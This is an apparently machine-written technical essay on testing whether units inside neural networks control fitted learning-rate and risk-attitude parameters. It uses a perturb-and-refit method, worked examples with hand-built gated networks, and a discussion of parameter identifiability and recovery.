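# Testing whether units inside a neural network control its fitted learning rate or risk attitude

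## Fitted parameters, network units and the perturb-and-refit test

Researchers who study how people and animals make decisions often summarise a series of choices with a behavioural model, a small equation with a few free parameters that predicts each choice from what the subject has seen so far. One parameter may describe how fast the subject learns from reward, and another how strongly it avoids gambles. The method also works on artificial neural networks because it requires only a record of choices and outcomes. Experimenters can also inspect and change every component of a network. Some researchers have therefore searched trained networks for components that set the fitted parameters, and have tested the candidates by changing them and fitting the model again.

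A network might, for example, play a two-armed bandit, a task with two options that each pay out with an unknown probability. An experimenter fits a standard learning model to its choices and gets a learning rate, α, of 0.3. In other versions of the task, α is 0.15 or 0.5, and the activity of one unit in the network rises and falls with it. This correlation doesn't establish that the unit sets α. If the unit does set α, someone could speed up or slow down the network's learning by adjusting one number, without retraining anything. If it doesn't, the same adjustment may do nothing or may disturb something else. A "unit" here is any internal component proposed as the carrier of a parameter, such as a single neuron, a direction in the network's activation space, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks those activations down into many rarely active parts.

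### What the parameters measure

The usual model of learning is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which came out of research on animal conditioning. It assigns each option an estimated value V. After the agent picks an option and receives reward r, the estimate for that option changes:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the estimate closes. With α = 0.3 and V = 0.5, a reward of 1 moves V up to 0.65, and no reward on the next trial moves it down to 0.455. With this α, the rule gives the latest outcome a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147, so α also determines how quickly old outcomes stop mattering. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives a more general rule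 whose prediction error includes the value of the next situation. In a simple bandit, the choice doesn't affect what comes next, so that term drops out.

A second equation turns values into choices. With two options it is a logistic curve:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The choice rule's slope β measures how consistently the agent chooses, and many papers call it the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent chooses between two options at random. When one option is worth 0.2 more than the other, the agent picks it 73% of the time at β = 5 and 98% of the time at β = 20.

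Fitting the model means finding the α and β that make the observed choices most probable. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) notes that engineers use equations of this kind as algorithms for solving bandit problems, while behavioural scientists use them to characterise subjects. Characterising a subject this way does not imply that the subject runs the algorithm. A fitted α of 0.3 means only that the equation fits the choices best at that value. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) reports fitted values of α = 0.44 ± 0.31 and β = 3.9 ± 1.8 for 23 people learning from reward.

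Risk attitude needs a different model, because in the standard tasks the agent sees the odds and has nothing to learn. Suppose it can choose between 25 points for certain and a coin flip that pays 100 points or nothing. Most researchers use a model from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of risky choice. The model first converts an amount x into a subjective value, u(x) = x^ρ, where the exponent ρ is the utility curvature. With ρ = 0.5, the 100 points are worth 10 and the 25 points are worth 5. The coin flip is then worth 5 on average, the same as the sure 25 points, even though it pays 50 points on average. An exponent below 1 means risk aversion over gains, and at ρ = 1 choices depend only on the average payoff.

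Losses get an extra multiplier, the loss aversion λ, so that losing x has the value −λx^ρ. An agent with ρ = 1 and λ = 2 is indifferent to a coin flip that wins 100 or loses 50. The model also allows for probability weighting, a distortion of the stated probabilities. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a common form of it:

w(p) = exp(−c(−ln p)^a)

Prelec's parameters are usually written α and β, but they are a and c here because the Greek letters are reserved for learning. With a = 0.65 and c = 1, the agent treats a 1% chance as about 7% and a 90% chance as about 79%, so it overvalues long shots and undervalues near-certainties. The model adds up the weighted values of each gamble's outcomes, and the logistic rule with slope β again produces the choice. An agent may turn down a fair coin flip because of ρ, λ or w(p), and a fit can offset a change in one of these with a change in another,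 so a claim that a unit controls "risk aversion" has to specify which parameter it means.

### How a network with frozen weights can have a learning rate

In machine learning, "learning rate" normally means the step size the optimiser, or training algorithm, uses to change the network's weights. The fitted α is a different quantity, which experimenters usually measure after training has ended and the weights no longer change.

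The network can still learn at that point because its activations carry information from one trial to the next. A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at every step, and if its inputs include the last action and the last reward, that state can hold a running record of which option has been rewarded. A language model instead has the earlier choices and their outcomes in its context window, the text it processes before each answer. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for language models that adapt entirely from reward shown in the context. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) traces the idea back to work on smaller networks in 2016.

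In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards, on 20,000 bandit problems of 100 trials each. They then set the optimiser's learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new problems. Within each problem, it came to favour the better option. On average it did better than two standard bandit algorithms, though worse than the theoretical optimum. When they withheld the reward input, it performed at chance.

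Wang and colleagues obtained the fitted learning rates from another experiment. The payoff probabilities now shifted during each episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and only the rewards indicated which kind it was. A good learner should use a higher α when payoffs shift quickly, because old outcomes become outdated sooner. To see whether the network did so, they grouped its choices into blocks of ten episodes of one kind and fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to each block. Models with a separate α for each block described the choices better than models with α fixed at 0.5, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. The estimates of α were higher in the blocks where payoffs shifted quickly.

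They ran the same analysis on choices from a Rescorla–Wagner learner with α fixed at 0.5. The extra freedom brought no benefit, and the fits returned the fixed parameters, so the fitting procedure doesn't produce the pattern by itself, at least when the learner matches the model. However, adding a lapse rate, which allows for choices unrelated to value, improved the fit to the LSTM's behaviour. The group took this as a sign that the network's algorithm is not exactly Rescorla–Wagner.

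In a follow-up by much of the same group, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave an LSTM a bandit task that earlier researchers had used with people, in which stable stretches of 100 trials alternate with volatile ones. They fitted α to a ten-trial window that moved forward one trial at a time, to track how it changed. As in the human data, α rose in the volatile stretches. The fitted values were orders of magnitude larger than the optimiser's learning rate during training, which was 0.00005.

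Language models yield fitted learning rates in the same way. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 in 200 runs of 100 trials per condition, with the outcomes of earlier trials in the prompt. The typical α fell between 0.09 and 0.22 when both options paid 25% of the time, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one paid 75% and the other 25%. In nearly every condition β was 5, the highest value the fit allowed. Wang, Ward and Zhang first interpret this as real determinism in the models' choices, but concede near the end that a poorly specified behavioural model might explain it. Either way, a parameter at its upper bound is a poor target for a perturbation, since the fit could not register an increase. The study also accessed the models through the providers' interfaces and analysed only their choices,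 so it provides no evidence about units.

A learning rate α can be fitted to a network's choices even if the network contains no such parameter. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) compared two agents on a simplified bandit in which one arm always gives a reward and the other never does. One was an ordinary recurrent agent. The other had its memory reset after every pull, but from the second pull onward its input included the identity of the rewarded arm. Both agents guessed on the first pull and chose correctly after that, averaging 9.5 rewards in ten pulls. Alver and Precup conclude that the recurrent state serves as a belief about which task the agent is in.

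That account has no step that multiplies a prediction error by a constant. After an unrewarded first pull, these agents switch arms, whereas a Rescorla–Wagner learner whose values both start at zero would be at 50/50. Fitting the model to the agents' choices will still return some α. The task is about as simple as a bandit can be, and a richer one might push a network toward something closer to incremental updating. But α may summarise a computation spread over many units, in which case no single unit sets it.

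### Why a correlation leaves the question open

The 2018 simulations show how easily correlations can arise. Wang and colleagues regressed the activity of each of the LSTM's 48 units on the true volatility of the environment. The relation was significant in 37% of the units, about 18 of them, after a strict correction for multiple tests. Since the fitted α also rises with volatility, many of these units probably correlate with α across conditions too, but it would be surprising if each of them controlled α.

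The single unit in the opening example may sit downstream of whatever determines α. When value estimates move in large steps, the network may switch options more often, and a unit whose activity tracks switching will then correlate with α too. Silencing that unit would not change the learning rate. Just as plausibly, the two could share a cause, such as frequent surprises that drive the unit's activity and, through a separate pathway, speed up updating. A unit can also carry accurate information that the rest of the network never uses, because its outgoing connections are close to zero or cancel out.

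All of these cases produce the same scatter plot as a unit that sets α. More conditions or longer runs would make the estimated correlation more precise but wouldn't tell them apart. Training a decoder to predict α from the activations doesn't help either, because a successful decoder shows that the activations contain information about α without showing whether that information affects choice.

### The test in outline

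The way out is to intervene. A perturb-and-refit test on the bandit network would go as follows.

1. Choose a candidate unit, and state beforehand which parameter it should control and in which direction.
2. Perturb the unit while the weights stay frozen. The experimenter can ablate it (remove its contribution), clamp it at a chosen value, or steer the network by adding a scaled direction to its activations; these methods have different side effects.
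3. Collect new choices from the perturbed network on the same kind of task. The old record won't do, because it comes from the intact network. In a bandit the perturbed network will also pick different arms and so see different rewards.
4. Fit the same behavioural model again, leaving all of its parameters free. Holding β at its old value would force any change in behaviour to show up in α.
5. Compare the estimates with those from the intact network, the target parameter along with all the others.

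Suppose the intact network gives α = 0.3 and β = 5, and clamping the unit low gives α = 0.12 and β = 4.9. If the drop in α is larger than the noise in the estimates, it supports the claim that the unit controls α, and the support is stronger if clamping the unit high raises α above 0.3. If β had also dropped to 2, the perturbation might simply have made the network worse at the task. If neither parameter had changed, the unit might be irrelevant to α, or other units might have compensated for the clamping.

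The steps are the same for risk attitude, but collecting choices is easier. When the task states the odds, the experimenter can give the intact and perturbed networks the same list of gambles, and no choice affects which gamble comes next. The list must be varied enough to identify the parameters. Coin flips over gains alone provide no information about λ, and because the probability is always one half, they provide very little about the shape of w(p). If a steered network accepts more of these coin flips, the refit cannot separate a change in ρ from a change in the weight the network gives a 50% chance.

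## Theory: small networks in which the controlling unit is known

In a trained network, nobody knows beforehand which unit, if any, controls a fitted parameter, so a perturb-and-refit test can give a wrong answer without anyone noticing. Someone who builds a network of two or three units by hand knows which unit is in control and can also derive how each perturbation should change α and β, with a few surprising results.

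### A gate that is the learning rate

Take a unit that stores the value of one option and updates it by

V_t = (1 − z)V_{t−1} + z·r_t

where r_t is the reward and z lies between 0 and 1. The right-hand side equals V_{t−1} + z(r_t − V_{t−1}), which is the Rescorla–Wagner rule with z in place of α. Engineers call z a gate, because it determines how much of the old value stays and how much of the new reward enters. Starting from V = 0, rewards of 1, 1 and 0 take V to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.357 when z = 0.3. With z = 0.1 the same rewards take it to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.171.

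To play a two-armed bandit, the network needs two of these units, V_A and V_B. Each unit's gate is z when the network has just chosen that unit's option and 0 otherwise. An output weight w multiplies the difference V_A − V_B before the logistic choice rule, so w is equivalent to β. Suppose z = 0.3, w = 5, and the experimenter has unlimited choice data to fit, so there is no estimation error.

| Change to the network | Refitted α | Refitted β |
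|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 5 |
| Lower the open gate z to 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cut the output weight w to 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Double the reward signal that enters V | 0.3 | 10 |
| Set z to zero from the first trial | undetermined | undetermined |
| Set w to zero | undetermined | undetermined |

Lowering the gate changes only α, and reducing the output weight changes only β, but it takes a long enough run to tell the two effects apart. After the rewards 1, 1 and 0 on option A, with B untried, the intact network picks A 86% of the time. Lowering the gate reduces that to 70%, and reducing the output weight brings it to 67%. After twenty rewards in a row, the network with the low gate has nearly caught up with the intact network and picks A 99% of the time, while the network with the weak output reaches only 88%.

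If the gate is zeroed from the start (z = 0), neither value ever leaves its starting point, and the network chooses at random. An α of zero fits random choices perfectly with any β, and so does a β of zero with any α. The fitting program will still return two numbers, but they can't show that α fell to zero while β stayed at 5. The network also behaves exactly as it would with w = 0, so refitting can't be used to distinguish a gate that controls learning from a weight that controls consistency. A better design is to let the network learn before perturbing it. If V_A has reached 0.6 and V_B 0.4, closing the gate fixes the probability of choosing A at 73%, whereas zeroing the output weight immediately makes the choices random.

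If the experimenter clamps both gates at 0.1 on every trial, regardless of which option the network chose, each reward updates both values equally. V_A and V_B then never separate, and the network again chooses at random. The gates do set α here, but they also assign each reward to the right option, so clamping them prevents the learning it was supposed to slow. Multiplying the gates by one third avoids this problem because a shut gate stays shut.

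### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

Common recurrent networks already contain something close to the update rule above. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, showed that a network must multiply incoming information by a factor g and its old state by 1 − g to handle the same input at a faster or slower pace. The network then forgets over roughly 1/g trials, or about three trials at g = 0.3 and ten at g = 0.1. With a separate g for each unit, the equation closely resembles the update of a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives a practical corollary, that moving a gated network to a uniformly faster or slower signal requires only rescaling its gates.

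In a trained network, g usually depends on the current input and state. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats it as an update rate that can differ between neurons and change from one moment to the next, with a constant rate as the special case. Clamping g removes that variation. If a network raises its learning rate when payoffs become volatile, as the LSTM trained by Wang and colleagues did, clamping the gate would hold α steady and also stop the network from adapting to volatility. Refitting α only on stretches with stable payoffs would detect the steady α but miss the lost adaptation.

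LSTMs add a complication, because they use separate gates for keeping and admitting information. Write f for the forget gate, which despite its name is the fraction of the old value that survives, and i for the input gate:

V_t = f·V_{t−1} + i·r_t

If i = 1 − f, this is the earlier rule. Tallec and Ollivier start their LSTMs near that relation but don't enforce it during training, and without it the refit gives

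α = 1 − f and β = w·i / (1 − f)

With f = 0.7, i = 0.3 and w = 5, lowering only the input gate to 0.1 shrinks every value to a third of its former size but does not alter how quickly it changes, so α stays at 0.3 and β drops to 1.67. From the same starting point, raising only the forget gate to 0.9 lowers α to 0.1 and triples β to 15. The input gate alone therefore has no effect on α, even though it admits new rewards. To change only α, the experimenter has to move both gates together.

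Hirschi (2026), in *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning*, works out the matching change for physical systems that approach their surroundings at a steady rate. The equation is the same, with an outside temperature in place of the reward. Hirschi set the weights of a one-unit LSTM by hand to reproduce a cooling object, after removing the usual squashing of inputs and outputs. Changing only the biases (constant terms) of the forget and input gates then made it reproduce other cooling rates. In the notation used here, the rates ran from about z = 0.05 to z = 0.39. The largest error was 0.00221 degrees, on temperatures between 20 and 50, which was within the limit of 0.003 that Hirschi had derived in advance. The experiment involves no choices or rewards, but it is an example of a known-answer check with a tolerance set beforehand.

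### One pathway, two parameters

The gated network treats good and bad surprises alike. Suppose instead that positive prediction errors use a rate α⁺ and negative ones a rate α⁻, each set by its own unit. For an option that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, the estimate rises by α⁺(1 − V) with probability p and falls by α⁻V with probability 1 − p. It stops drifting where the two balance:

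pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V

V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With equal rates, V settles around p, the true average. For a coin flip (p = 0.5) with α⁺ = 0.3 and α⁻ = 0.1, it settles around 0.75. The value of a second option that always pays 0.5 settles at exactly 0.5 whatever the rates, because the error shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches the payment. At β = 5, a network with those average values picks the coin flip 78% of the time, although both options pay the same on average. With the two rates swapped, the coin flip's value settles around 0.25 and the network picks it 22% of the time.

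So a unit that sets α⁺ affects both learning and risk attitude. If both rates start at 0.1 and α⁺ alone is raised to 0.3, the estimate on the coin flip closes a fifth of its remaining distance per trial on average, up from a tenth, and the preference for risk rises from 50% to 78%. Researchers might call this a learning-rate unit if they fitted only a learning model, or a risk unit if they looked only at gambles. Whether the perturbation counts as clean depends on the behavioural model. It changes one parameter in a model with separate α⁺ and α⁻, but two in a model with a single α and a utility curve, where the second change looks like an off-target effect.

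A fitted utility curve can also account for the asymmetry's whole effect. The network with α⁺ = 0.1 and α⁻ = 0.3 is indifferent between the coin flip and a sure 0.25. So is an agent with utility curvature ρ = 0.5, as in the earlier choice between 25 sure points and a coin flip for 100. An experimenter who used only coin flips would therefore fit a utility curve to a network that has none. Varying the odds distinguishes the two. When the chance of winning is 90%, the asymmetric network values the gamble at 0.75 and the agent with the curve values it at 0.81. When the chance is 10%, the values are 0.036 and 0.01.

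The asymmetric rule comes from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning whose algorithms account for the variability of rewards as well as their average. In *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (2012), Niv, Edlund and colleagues tested it on 16 people, who learned about five slot machines by trial and error. One machine always paid 20 cents, one always paid 40 cents, two paid nothing, and the fifth paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. The group fitted the choices with an ordinary learning model, one with a utility curve, and one with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors. The machine that always paid 40 cents helps to distinguish the last two, because a utility curve should distort the value of sure payments as well as risky ones. According to *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement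 learning*, a review, the model with separate rates fitted best, and people with a higher rate for negative errors were more averse to risk. This is a correlation across 16 people, and the study did not change anyone's learning rate.

*Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning* generalises the rule by passing the whole prediction error through a utility function. This in effect distorts probabilities as well as rewards. With suitable functions, the agents behave as prospect theory predicts: their risk preferences differ for gains and losses, and their subjective probabilities are a curved function of the actual ones. The network with α⁻ three times α⁺ is a simple example because it values a 50% chance as if it were 25%. In the standard risk model, a change in that network's learning rates could therefore appear as a change in w(p).

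The link between learning and risk exists only where the network has to learn the odds from experience. In the standard gambling tasks, which state the odds, perturbing the two pathways should not change the choices. Free choice can also make even a network with equal learning rates look risk-averse, because after unlucky outcomes from the risky option the network tends to avoid it and so fails to correct its low estimate. A higher α makes the estimate swing more widely, so moving the single gate of the earlier network could shift risk attitude as well. Niv and colleagues mixed the choices with forced trials, which offer only one option and keep the estimates more current.

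Prediction errors may also affect risk attitude without changing the learning rates. In *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021) use a theory of the basal ganglia to predict that a positive error should make the next choice riskier and a negative error more cautious. They report that people in a bandit task behaved this way, and argue that neither utility curves nor changes in learning rates explain it. A unit that carries prediction errors could then shift risk attitude without changing either fitted learning rate.

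Distributional reinforcement learning builds on the same asymmetry by giving many value units different ratios of α⁺ to α⁻. Each unit settles at a different value, and together they represent the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. For example, three units might value the coin flip at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while all three value the sure option at 0.5. A readout that averages them is risk-neutral. If an experimenter removes the optimistic unit without changing the readout weights, the value of the coin flip drops to 0.25 and that of the sure option to 0.33, and at β = 5 the network picks the coin flip 40% of the time. Removing the pessimistic unit instead makes the network favor the coin flip. Both removals also shrink the range of values, which would appear partly as a lower β in a refit. Each unit can shift the network's risk attitude, but that attitude depends on the balance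 among all three.

### A parameter spread over many units

The same thing can happen to a learning rate. Let 100 units store the value of each option, all with gates at 0.3, and let the output average them. Lowering one gate to 0.1 brings the weight of the latest reward from 0.3 to 0.298, a change that no realistic fit would detect. Deleting that unit leaves α at 0.3 and reduces β by 1%. Only when the experimenter lowers all 100 gates does α fall to 0.1. The negative results for single units would be correct, because no single unit controls α, even though the gates jointly determine it. (Real networks can hide a contribution in a further way, when redundant units take over from a damaged one.)

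Lowering half of the gates produces a mixture of fast and slow units that no Rescorla–Wagner learner behaves like. The latest reward gets a weight of 0.2, as it would for a learner with α = 0.2, but a reward fifteen outcomes further back still has a weight of 0.011, against 0.007 for that learner. The refit will return an α between those of the fast and slow units, and comparing α before and after will not show that the shape of the memory has changed too.

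Loss aversion can be spread across units in the same way. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard and Daunizeau, 2024) describes a model in which each unit in one layer responds to its own mixture of possible gains and losses, and the value of a gamble is a weighted sum over the layer. The model's units saturate, but a linear version with three units illustrates the point. Suppose the units respond to gains with strengths 2, 2 and 1 and to losses with strengths 1, 3 and 6. The totals are 5 for gains and 10 for losses, so λ is 2. Removing the first unit raises λ to 3, and removing the third lowers it to 1, which means no loss aversion. Removing any unit changes λ if that unit's ratio of losses to gains differs from the whole layer's. An ablation that changes λ is therefore weak evidence that the unit has a special role.

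Brochard and Daunizeau's model also adjusts its connections to the range of gains and losses it encounters, and λ shifts as a result. They re-analysed two brain-imaging experiments that differed in the range of possible gains and found that people's loss aversion adapted to the range. If an artificial network adapts in this way, the intact and perturbed versions must be given the same gambles in the same order, or the task could change the target parameter.

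Trained networks can also have a fitted risk attitude that nobody designed. In *A Neural Circuit Framework for Economic Choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2025) trained 20 recurrent networks to choose between goods that differed in type, quantity and probability, and measured each network's risk attitude by fitting an exponent on the probability. On average the networks were close to risk-neutral, as the training objective required, but some were mildly risk-seeking and others mildly risk-averse. The relative values of the goods, by contrast, were stored in the input weights. A search limited to units might miss a parameter stored in the connections, even if it is easy to locate there.

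### Calibrating the test

These networks are mainly useful as controls. A positive control is a case in which the effect is certainly present, so a method that misses it must be at fault. Here the experimenter would hide the gate among other units, run the whole procedure without knowing which unit it is, and count how often the test picks it out. The output weight serves as a negative control for α, as does a unit that copies V but has no outgoing connections. The network with two learning rates should produce shifts in both learning and risk attitude. In the network with 100 gates, the procedure should find no convincing evidence that a single unit is in control. If it picks one anyway, it is producing false positives, which are much easier to discover here than in a language model.

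The behavioural fit needs a similar check, and *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, provides an example. They simulated agents that followed known learning rules, then trained very small GRUs to predict the agents' choices. The GRUs predicted the choices about as well as the rules that generated them, and the best GRU had as many units as the true rule had changing quantities. The paper also distinguishes quantities that change with experience from parameters that stay fixed, which helps in choosing candidate units. In the gated network, V is a changing quantity and z is a parameter, so a unit that tracks value closely is probably the wrong place to look for α.

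Small networks can also model real behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues fitted GRUs of one to four units to the choices of monkeys, rats, mice and people, and these often outperformed more than 30 classical models at predicting those choices. The fitted networks also revealed learning rates that varied, unlike that of the hand-built gate, whose z is constant. In a hand-built network, the behavioural model is exactly right and each component has one or two known functions. Neither is guaranteed in a large trained network, and success on the small one shows only that the test can find a controlling unit where one exists.

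Results from the other half of Hirschi's thesis suggest that the theory partly holds in trained networks. Hirschi trained a 64-unit LSTM 100 times to predict the moisture of wood that responds to the weather over about ten hours. He then searched for two numbers, one to add to all the forget-gate biases and one to add to all the input-gate biases, that would make each network predict the moisture of thinner or thicker wood. Thinner wood dries faster, so the forget-gate biases should go down, and they did in all 100 networks. For wood with a 100-hour response they went up in all 100, as predicted. For 1,000-hour wood they also went up on average, but in some networks they went down. The input-gate shifts had the predicted sign on average, but for every type of wood some were positive and some negative. This may be because the input gate affects the size of the stored value and not how fast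 it changes, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. The search also shifted all 64 gates of each kind together and chose the shifts for their predictive accuracy, so the results support the idea that forget gates jointly set a network's time scale but don't show whether any single gate does.

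## Simulation and statistics: what a shift in a refitted parameter can show

The refits of the hand-built networks were accurate because the number of choices was unlimited and the behavioural model was correct. Real experiments have neither advantage. A refit can then show a change in α or ρ that did not happen, or fail to show one that did, and collecting more choices corrects only some of these errors.

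### How α and β stand in for each other

One learner has α = 0.2 and β = 5, and another has α = 0.5 and β = 2. Both start with values of zero and have tried only option A. Their choices depend on the signal β(V_A − V_B), the input to the logistic curve. The table gives this signal after various outcomes, with the probability of choosing A again in brackets.

| Outcomes on A so far | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
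|---|---|---|
| One reward | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Two rewards | 1.8 (86%) | 1.5 (82%) |
| Ten rewards | 4.5 (99%) | 2.0 (88%) |
| One reward, then four trials without | 0.4 (60%) | 0.1 (52%) |

After one reward the learners are identical, because the signal is then just α times β. After two rewards they differ by four percentage points. An 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level would require about 620 choices made after exactly two rewards. Long streaks again separate the learners much better. A task that moves on to a new problem after two or three outcomes therefore allows a precise estimate of the product αβ but provides little information about α or β separately.

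For this reason, errors in the estimates of α and β tend to run in opposite directions. If a perturbation seems to raise α and lower β in proportion, this trade-off is the first explanation to rule out. *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* describes a task with deterministic feedback in which the fit could not estimate the learning rate and the choice rule's temperature independently. The researchers fixed α at 0.06 and repeated the analysis with six other values between 0.01 and 0.20. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how strongly learned values drove choices on trials without feedback. Fixing α would not help test whether a unit controls it.

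A perturbation can also make a change in α harder to detect. If it lowers α from 0.3 to 0.1 and leaves β at 5, about 36 choices made after a single reward are enough to reveal the drop. If it also cuts β to 0.5, the choices become nearly random and the experimenter needs about 3,100. When a refit shows no change in α in a badly damaged network, the choices may contain too little information to reveal one.

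In a network, unlike in an animal, the experimenter can often read the probability of choosing A directly from the output, before a random draw turns it into a choice. For a Rescorla–Wagner learner that starts from zero, the log-odds of choosing A after two rewards divided by the log-odds after one equals 2 − α, whatever β is. A ratio of 1.8 means α = 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5 means α = 0.5, so two exact readings can replace hundreds of choices. If other stretches of the run imply a different α, the network isn't following the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

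### How curvature and probability weighting stand in for each other

The corresponding problem for risk attitude is worse, because with some lists of gambles no amount of data solves it. Suppose a gamble pays G with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its certainty equivalent (CE) is the sure amount that the agent values equally, so CE^ρ = w(p)·G^ρ. With Prelec's weighting function this gives

CE = G·w(p)^(1/ρ) = G·exp(−(c/ρ)(−ln p)^a)

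Indifference points depend on c and ρ only through the ratio c/ρ, so an agent with ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.5 has the same indifference points as an agent with ρ = 1 and c = 1, for every prize and every probability. With a = 0.65, both agents value a 10% chance of 100 points at 18 points, a 50% chance at 45 and a 90% chance at 79. Varying the odds identifies a, but it doesn't separate c from ρ.

A fitting program will still return a value for each. It gets these values from the choice noise, because the logistic rule applies β to differences in subjective value, and ρ affects how those differences grow with the stakes. The estimate of ρ therefore depends on an assumption about noise that few experimenters would want to defend. If the noise depended on the ratio of the two subjective values instead, the choices would contain no information about ρ beyond c/ρ.

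Fixing c at 1 removes the ambiguity by assumption. If a perturbation then raises the true c from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the true ρ at 1, the refitted ρ falls to 0.67. If the perturbation halves both parameters, the indifference points do not move, so the refit shows neither change.

Coin flips are the most common case. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens, which implies a ρ of about 0.71 if the model weights probabilities correctly, or that it treats a 50% chance as 38% if its utility is linear. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that testing only even odds misses most of any probability weighting, and that they didn't separate risk attitude from the usefulness of the tokens.

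Their results also show how large a shift has to be to be meaningful. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens over repeated runs, and it moved by up to 1.459 tokens depending on whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. A steering effect of one token would be smaller than this effect of layout. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the opposite problem, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. When choices vary this little, they only place ρ within a range. If a model always prefers the coin flip to a sure 9 tokens and always prefers a sure 10 to the coin flip, then with correct probability weighting its ρ could lie anywhere between 0.87 and 1, and a perturbation could move ρ across that whole range without changing any choices. Smaller steps between the sure amounts would narrow the range.

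Gambles with two non-zero prizes separate c from ρ. Under the usual convention, the higher prize gets the weight w(p) and the lower one gets 1 − w(p). For a coin flip between 100 and 50 points, the certainty equivalent is 82 for the agent with ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, and 73 for the agent with ρ = 1 and c = 1.

Another design cancels out the probability weights. With the probabilities fixed, the experimenter finds the prize x that makes "x or 10" as attractive as "100 or 20", and then the prize y that makes "y or 10" as attractive as "x or 20". The steps from 100 to x and from x to y then have equal subjective value, whatever w(p) is. The two steps are equal in size if ρ = 1, and the second is larger if ρ is below 1. Estimating loss aversion also requires suitable gambles, and in one language-model experiment the choices allowed no estimate of λ.

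### What recovery studies have found

Parameter recovery shows how much these problems affect a particular design. The experimenter simulates choices from known parameter values, using the same task and number of trials, then fits the model and compares the estimates with the true values.

Some parameters of a model can be recovered much more accurately than others. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* examines a task in which each trial has two successive choices, each with its own learning rate. With 200 trials, the correlation between true and recovered values was 0.95 for the second-stage learning rate but 0.54 for the first-stage one. The first-stage correlation rose to 0.68 with 1,000 trials and 0.92 with 5,000. Adding reaction times to the fit raised it to 0.68 with 200 trials, but many artificial networks have no equivalent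 of a reaction time.

Models that combine learning with risk attitude don't necessarily recover their parameters better. The model in *A learning mechanism shaping risk preferences* had both learning rates and a utility parameter, and all its recovery correlations were above 0.55. The recovered learning rate for positive errors correlated at −0.243 with β when the task involved gains, and at 0.248 with the utility parameter when it involved losses. These trade-offs are weak, but if perturbing units has only a small effect, that effect could easily be weaker.

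Recovered parameters can correlate highly with the true values and still be too imprecise to reveal a small shift. Suppose the true α values in a recovery study are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 and the correlation is 0.9. If the errors are unbiased, their standard deviation is about 0.11, and the difference between two separate fits has a standard deviation of about 0.16. A real drop from 0.3 to 0.2 is smaller than that, so a single pair of fits could not reliably detect it. Correlation also doesn't measure bias, since estimates that were always half the true value would correlate with it perfectly. For a perturb-and-refit test, the useful result is the error at the parameter values of interest.

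The simulations should cover a grid of true parameter values. *Learning environment-specific learning rates* crossed four learning rates for positive prediction errors, four for negative ones and four values of β, and simulated 36 participants for each of the 64 combinations. *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* also varied the value that learners assign to an option before trying it. It simulated 30 datasets for each combination of five starting values and seven pairs of learning rates, 1,050 in all. The grid should include the starting value because an optimistic learner meets mostly negative prediction errors at first. If a perturbation makes a network more optimistic and the behavioural model fixes the starting value at zero, the change has to show up in some other parameter.

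### When the behavioural model is wrong

Recovery simulations normally use the same model to generate and to fit the choices, so they can't show that a network follows a different rule. The best-studied example is people's tendency to repeat a choice regardless of its outcome. If a behavioural model has no term for this tendency, its learning parameters have to account for the repetition.

Suppose a learner with β = 5 chooses A twice and is rewarded only the first time. If its learning rates are α⁺ = 0.5 for positive errors and α⁻ = 0.2 for negative ones, V_A rises to 0.5 and then falls to 0.4, so the signal for A is 2.0. A second learner with both rates at 0.5 ends with V_A = 0.25 and a signal of 1.25. If the second learner also has a habit that adds 0.75 to the signal for the option it has just chosen, its signal is 2.0 as well, and a fit that leaves out the habit will lower α⁻ to account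 for it.

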